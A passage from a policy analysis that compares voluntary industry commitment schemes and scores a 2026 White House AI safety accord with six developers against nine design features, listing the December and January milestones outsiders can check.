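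SB 53 could lead companies to write longer frameworks with fewer firm promises, because it tells them which subjects a framework must cover but lets them decide how strict to be on each. The institute's reviewers found a similar pattern, in which the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

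## Which design features go with kept milestones

Nobody has randomly assigned deadlines, auditors and fines to industries, so the evidence for any design feature comes from about a dozen schemes that also differ in industry, period and difficulty. Nine features that a scheme either has or lacks can combine in 512 ways, so a feature that all the successful schemes share may be there by coincidence. The most useful cases are the few where somebody changed one feature and left most of the others unchanged.

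### What companies owe, and which company owes it

The oil tanker treaties come closest to showing that compliance rises when a rule requires an action that can be checked. Operators complied far better with a rule on ballast tanks, which inspectors could see, than with an earlier rule on discharges at sea. This is better evidence than most because the industry and the goal stayed the same. However, ports could also detain ships that broke the new rule, which may explain some of the improvement.

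In voluntary schemes such as the cocoa protocol, companies have mostly delivered documents. Documents are easy to produce as well as easy to check, so this does not prove that being easy to check is what makes companies keep a promise. The European car makers missed their target, which was as easy to check as any. Without checkable wording, no one can know whether a company has delivered, but such wording is only modest evidence that it will.

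Industry-wide targets have a poor record. The car makers' associations, the Consumer Goods Forum and the cocoa partners all missed theirs. When the European Union gave each car maker its own target, the industry met the new average early, though the law also introduced fines. Most companies with their own 2020 emissions targets also reported meeting them, but they had chosen the targets themselves. The main counterexample is the plastics scheme, which published each company's progress by name but still fell far short as a group.

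There is less evidence linking kept milestones to making one executive responsible. Chief executives signed the yearly self-assessments under Responsible Care, and their plants improved no faster than other plants. Nuclear executives are also accountable for their plants, but to inspectors who make repeat visits.

### Interim dates

The car makers met their interim milestone for 2003 but missed the final one. The problem was that the interim milestone required too small a cut. If it had required a cut in proportion to the time elapsed, eight thirteenths of the full 46 grams, the average would have had to fall to about 158 grams by 2003. The European companies were at 163.7, so the same data would have shown, five years before the deadline, that they were 6 grams behind.

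A missed interim milestone gives early warning of failure, but that helps only if somebody acts on it. The English food industry had not reached its first-year milestone for sugar when the programme ended, and the chocolate industry's missed deadlines were just replaced with later ones. Interim deadlines have a better record when there is a penalty for missing them, as there was for the volunteers in the proofreading experiment.

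The closest thing to a direct test of whether deadlines help comes from research on government promises. For about three decades, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has selected major promises from each G7 summit and scored every member's compliance before the next. Members get +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. John Kirton, the research group's director, and his colleagues Nikolai Roudev and Laura Sunderland studied health promises that leaders made between 1996 and 2006, when the summits included Russia. In a 2007 article in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, they advised leaders to define such promises more clearly and set a one-year deadline for them.

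The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it has limits. Leaders decide which promises get a date, and they may prefer to date those they already have money for. The scoring period also favours short deadlines, because analysts can score a promise due within a year after its deadline, but can judge a ten-year promise only on its first steps. The study covers one subject over one decade, and the promises came from governments that meet every year, which few industry schemes can match.

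The group's percentages are also easy to misread, because it converts its scores so that −1 (no compliance) becomes 0% and 0 (partial compliance) becomes 50%. Suppose that three of seven members comply fully, three comply partly and one does nothing. The average score is +0.29, or 64%, although only 43% of the members complied fully. Comparing summit compliance with a delivery rate for companies therefore requires knowing how the analysts counted partial performance.

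### Reporting and checking

Regular reporting in a fixed format is the best-supported way to detect slippage. Researchers could find the dropped 2020 emissions targets because CDP asks companies the same questions every year, and readers of the plastics scheme's yearly reports had three years' warning of the shortfall. The AI Elections Accord set no common format or date for reporting, so the Brennan Center had to piece the companies' answers together.

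None of this shows that reporting makes companies keep their commitments. Plastics companies and car makers reported on time for years while they fell behind. Companies that expect criticism may stop reporting, as some with emissions targets seem to have done. A reporting rule works better if the organiser lists every signatory each time and marks those that did not report, which the US cybersecurity agency did not do on its page for the Secure by Design pledge.

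Verification is the only one of these features that researchers have tested by comparing members with non-members before and after it was introduced. They found no discernible effect under Responsible Care, and the more favourable findings on ISO 14001 come from plants that chose to be certified.

What auditors check matters. Responsible Care's auditors looked for a management system, whereas inspectors of clothing factories in Bangladesh looked for particular hazards and nuclear inspection teams look for particular faults. The clothing and nuclear schemes have better records, although inspections were only one of several pressures on the companies. The evidence suggests that auditing adds little to a vague promise, but does not settle how much it adds to a precise one.

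### Penalties and the threat of a law

The schemes with the better records in clothing and nuclear power both had a way to penalize failure, and car makers moved faster once they faced fines. No other feature recurs as consistently, but few of these penalties came from promises that companies could freely make and break. The clothing brands had signed a contract, a regulator backed the nuclear industry's own inspectors, and the law imposed the car makers' fines.

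Unenforced penalties do little, as Responsible Care's unused power to expel members suggests. Even an enforced fine may only lead companies to promise less, as it did with the players in Singapore. Penalties aren't always necessary, since most companies reported meeting 2020 emissions targets they had chosen themselves.

Lawmakers can threaten companies with larger penalties than any trade association can. The most persuasive case is English milk drinks. While the government was threatening to tax these drinks, their makers cut sugar by more than yogurt makers did. In the cocoa industry, the threat faded once companies had signed their commitments, and they missed one deadline after another.

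A threat seems to work best when the government ties it to a target and a date, as it did for milk drinks. In 2023 AI companies faced only a general prospect of regulation.

### Who belongs, and how the terms can change

A group's size probably matters less than whether its members can see one another's work and lose something if another member fails. In theory, a company in a small group of similar companies is less able to hide and more likely to believe that its own effort matters. The nuclear operators fit this theory well, and the Consumer Goods Forum, with 400 members, fits as the opposite case. But the European car makers were also a fairly small group of similar companies, and they failed together, while the Bangladesh Accord started with dozens of brands and did much better.

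Of these design features, a rule for changing the commitment has the least evidence on whether it goes with kept milestones. Such a rule is useful because it leaves a record of changes. Outsiders can follow changes to Anthropic's safety goals because the company keeps the old wording online, whereas companies that dropped their 2020 emissions targets left no such record. However, a rule that only requires an explanation, like the one in the Seoul text, does not stop a company from weakening its commitment.

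Downs and colleagues' argument about trade agreements suggests a stricter rule: a company could relax a promise but would have to pay for it. Even without a payment, a scheme could require notice of a change some months before the due date and keep judging the company against the original text. No industry scheme with a published record appears to have done both.

### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

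The accord between the White House and Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI offers a chance to apply these findings before anyone knows the result. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which had become part of his rocket company, SpaceX, and the White House now lists SpaceX as the member. The text fills one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control at length:

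- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
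- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies face no penalty for ignoring these commitments. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that they also have no duty to publish what their auditors find. The government did not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

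The verbs are weak too. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments, who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove a breach. The former official also says the companies use "will" only to promise to meet regularly and set standards. This is slightly too harsh, because the signatories also state near the end that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is a promise, though one without a date.

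The dates came 65 days later, on 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had created in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December (CNA). The minimum standards and the first board review are to follow by 31 January. The year-end list also includes roadmaps for dealing with cybersecurity and biosecurity risks (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

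### The accord, feature by feature

| Feature | The accord after 3 December | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable action | Outsiders can check whether a company hired an auditor, but "robust" controls have no measure | Partly |
| Named responsible party | Each company owes every step itself | Present |
| Interim dates | Two dates a month apart, but none for finishing an audit or putting the controls to work | Partly |
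| Reporting on a fixed day and in a fixed format | One announcement about process, with no common form and no later reports | Absent |
| Verification | An external auditor that the company picks and whose findings it can keep private | Partly |
| Cost for failure | None | Absent |
| Regulatory threat | The signatories accept that laws may one day make sense, but the president opposes new rules | Partly |
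| Few and similar members | Five rival developers and their main chip supplier | Present |
| Rule for changing the promise | The companies and the White House announced none | Absent |

The accord has two of the nine features, partly has four and lacks three. It had no dates in September, so the December meeting clearly improved it. But it still lacks a consequence for failure, the feature most common in schemes with better records.

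The score for regulatory threat is the hardest to settle. Trump says AI companies understand they have to police themselves. His task force has taken a sterner tone. When it told AI companies to report incidents, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its leaders is Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). His agency was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies may fear making a false statement about their auditors more than missing a deadline.

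Other regulators set deadlines that they have more power to enforce. PYMNTS notes that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. A bank that ignores its supervisor can expect consequences, but nobody has said what would happen to an AI company that has no auditor on 1 January.

The accord's membership is weaker than it looks, because a signatory that wants to relax its commitments can point to rivals outside the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 White House commitments, are not members, and neither is any Chinese developer. The six members can easily watch one another, and five of them compete directly. The sixth, Nvidia, earns most of its money by selling chips to the others.

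The task force will also talk to the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Faisal. The Forum would be a natural place to set a common reporting format for the accord. However, Nvidia and xAI were not among its six members at the end of 2024, so unless they have joined since, two of the accord's six signatories will report through a group they don't belong to.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, which could supply more of the missing design features. The nuclear industry's self-regulatory organisation works alongside a regulator that can close a plant, but American AI developers have no equivalent regulator.

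### What defenders and critics make of it

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant positive step because the leaders of every major American developer had committed to controls and several layers of audit. He argued that it should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a self-regulatory standard. He thinks it leaves other questions about governing the most advanced AI unanswered. Semafor wrote that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

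Dario Amodei, one of the signatories, was guarded at the signing, saying that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Several critics object that the companies will assess their own compliance. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the accord lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* includes similar complaints. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, observed that the signatories did not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University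 of Sydney, found the accord "deeply unimpressive" because it sets out no consequences for a breach.

The December dates make it possible to say that a company has not hired an auditor, but they do not define what the auditor should look for. Faisal notes that the White House left the "critical areas" for the new controls undefined. The September text does name cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to other systems, which gives the companies a starting point, but it does not set standards for these subjects.

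Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, objects to relying on pledges at all. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Biden administration knew voluntary pledges would not be enough and followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overturned. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic, so he is hardly hostile to the industry. Sanger sees one advance on 2023 because he believes the companies have agreed to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle. The accord's third layer calls only for an external auditor or evaluator, and the pledges on embedding came from Amodei and Sam Altman separately, two weeks earlier.

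The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, complained that the companies said nothing about slowing down, which several of their leaders had favoured in mid-September. He is right about the omission, and it affects how much the accord could achieve even if every company kept it. All four layers concern procedures for finding and fixing problems, and none requires a company to delay a model while it fixes one. A company could therefore meet every December and January milestone and still release a model that its auditor thought unsafe. Responsible Care had the same weakness. The accord's signatories do promise to fix the problems their auditors identify, but they have set no deadline for doing so.

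### What outsiders can check on each date

| Due | Milestone | What outsiders could see | What would count as slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Who leads it, whom it reports to and when it started | The company renames an existing team without giving it new powers, or names nobody |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, the date of the contract and what it covers | The company signs in January, or the contract covers a single product |
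| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls | The announcement itself | The company announces nothing, or repeats its existing safety framework |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards | The text, if the company publishes it | The company claims to have standards but shows none, or they contain no measurable minimum |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a board committee review compliance | The date of the meeting and the committee's members | No meeting takes place, though the company can reply that it aimed to hold one |

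Six companies each committed to five steps, so there are 30 results to check, plus the roadmaps. Only the six announcements are public by nature. For the other 24 results, outsiders depend on companies volunteering the information or on someone asking for it. A senator's letter drew replies from 85% of the election accord's signatories, so a letter in early January would probably be the easiest way to get a count of completed steps.

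Companies could also reinterpret the December commitment. In September they agreed to work with an "auditor or evaluator", while in December they agreed to hire an auditor. A company that already lets a research group test its models could claim that this is enough. Anyone tracking the commitments should decide beforehand whether to accept that claim. The fairest test is probably whether the outsider has a continuing contract that covers the company's controls, because the September commitment includes an assessment of whether those controls work.

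Keeping the milestone will be weaker evidence of the accord's effect at some companies than at others. Anthropic announced its contract with Accenture 11 days before it signed the accord and has since let a METR team in, so it may have met the auditor milestone before that milestone was set. OpenAI created a safety and security committee of its board in 2024. Both companies deserve credit for these steps, but the accord did not cause them. Nvidia and SpaceX are more informative cases because they had announced no comparable arrangements by early December.

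The January standards are the hardest item to judge. The White House statement does not make clear whether the six companies will share one minimum or each write its own. If they share one, an outsider could rank them all against the same text. If each writes its own, the least ambitious company could set a minimum it already meets, much as most players in Singapore pledged limits above what they were already producing.

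The government will have an early chance to publish the results, because the task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That period ends on 1 February, the day after the January milestones fall due, if it runs from Trump's announcement on 4 October. It ends around 12 February if it runs from mid-October, when the task force adopted its charter (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Nobody has said that the report will list which companies met their milestones, but a short table of names and dates would take officials very little work.

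The same six companies have faced a shared deadline before, under the Seoul commitments. Four of them seem to have had final safety frameworks in place when the Paris summit opened, while Nvidia and xAI published theirs later. This is a rough guide, because hiring an auditor in 28 days is a different task from writing a framework in nine months, but it suggests that one or two companies will probably be late on 1 January and that it will be worth counting again in the summer.
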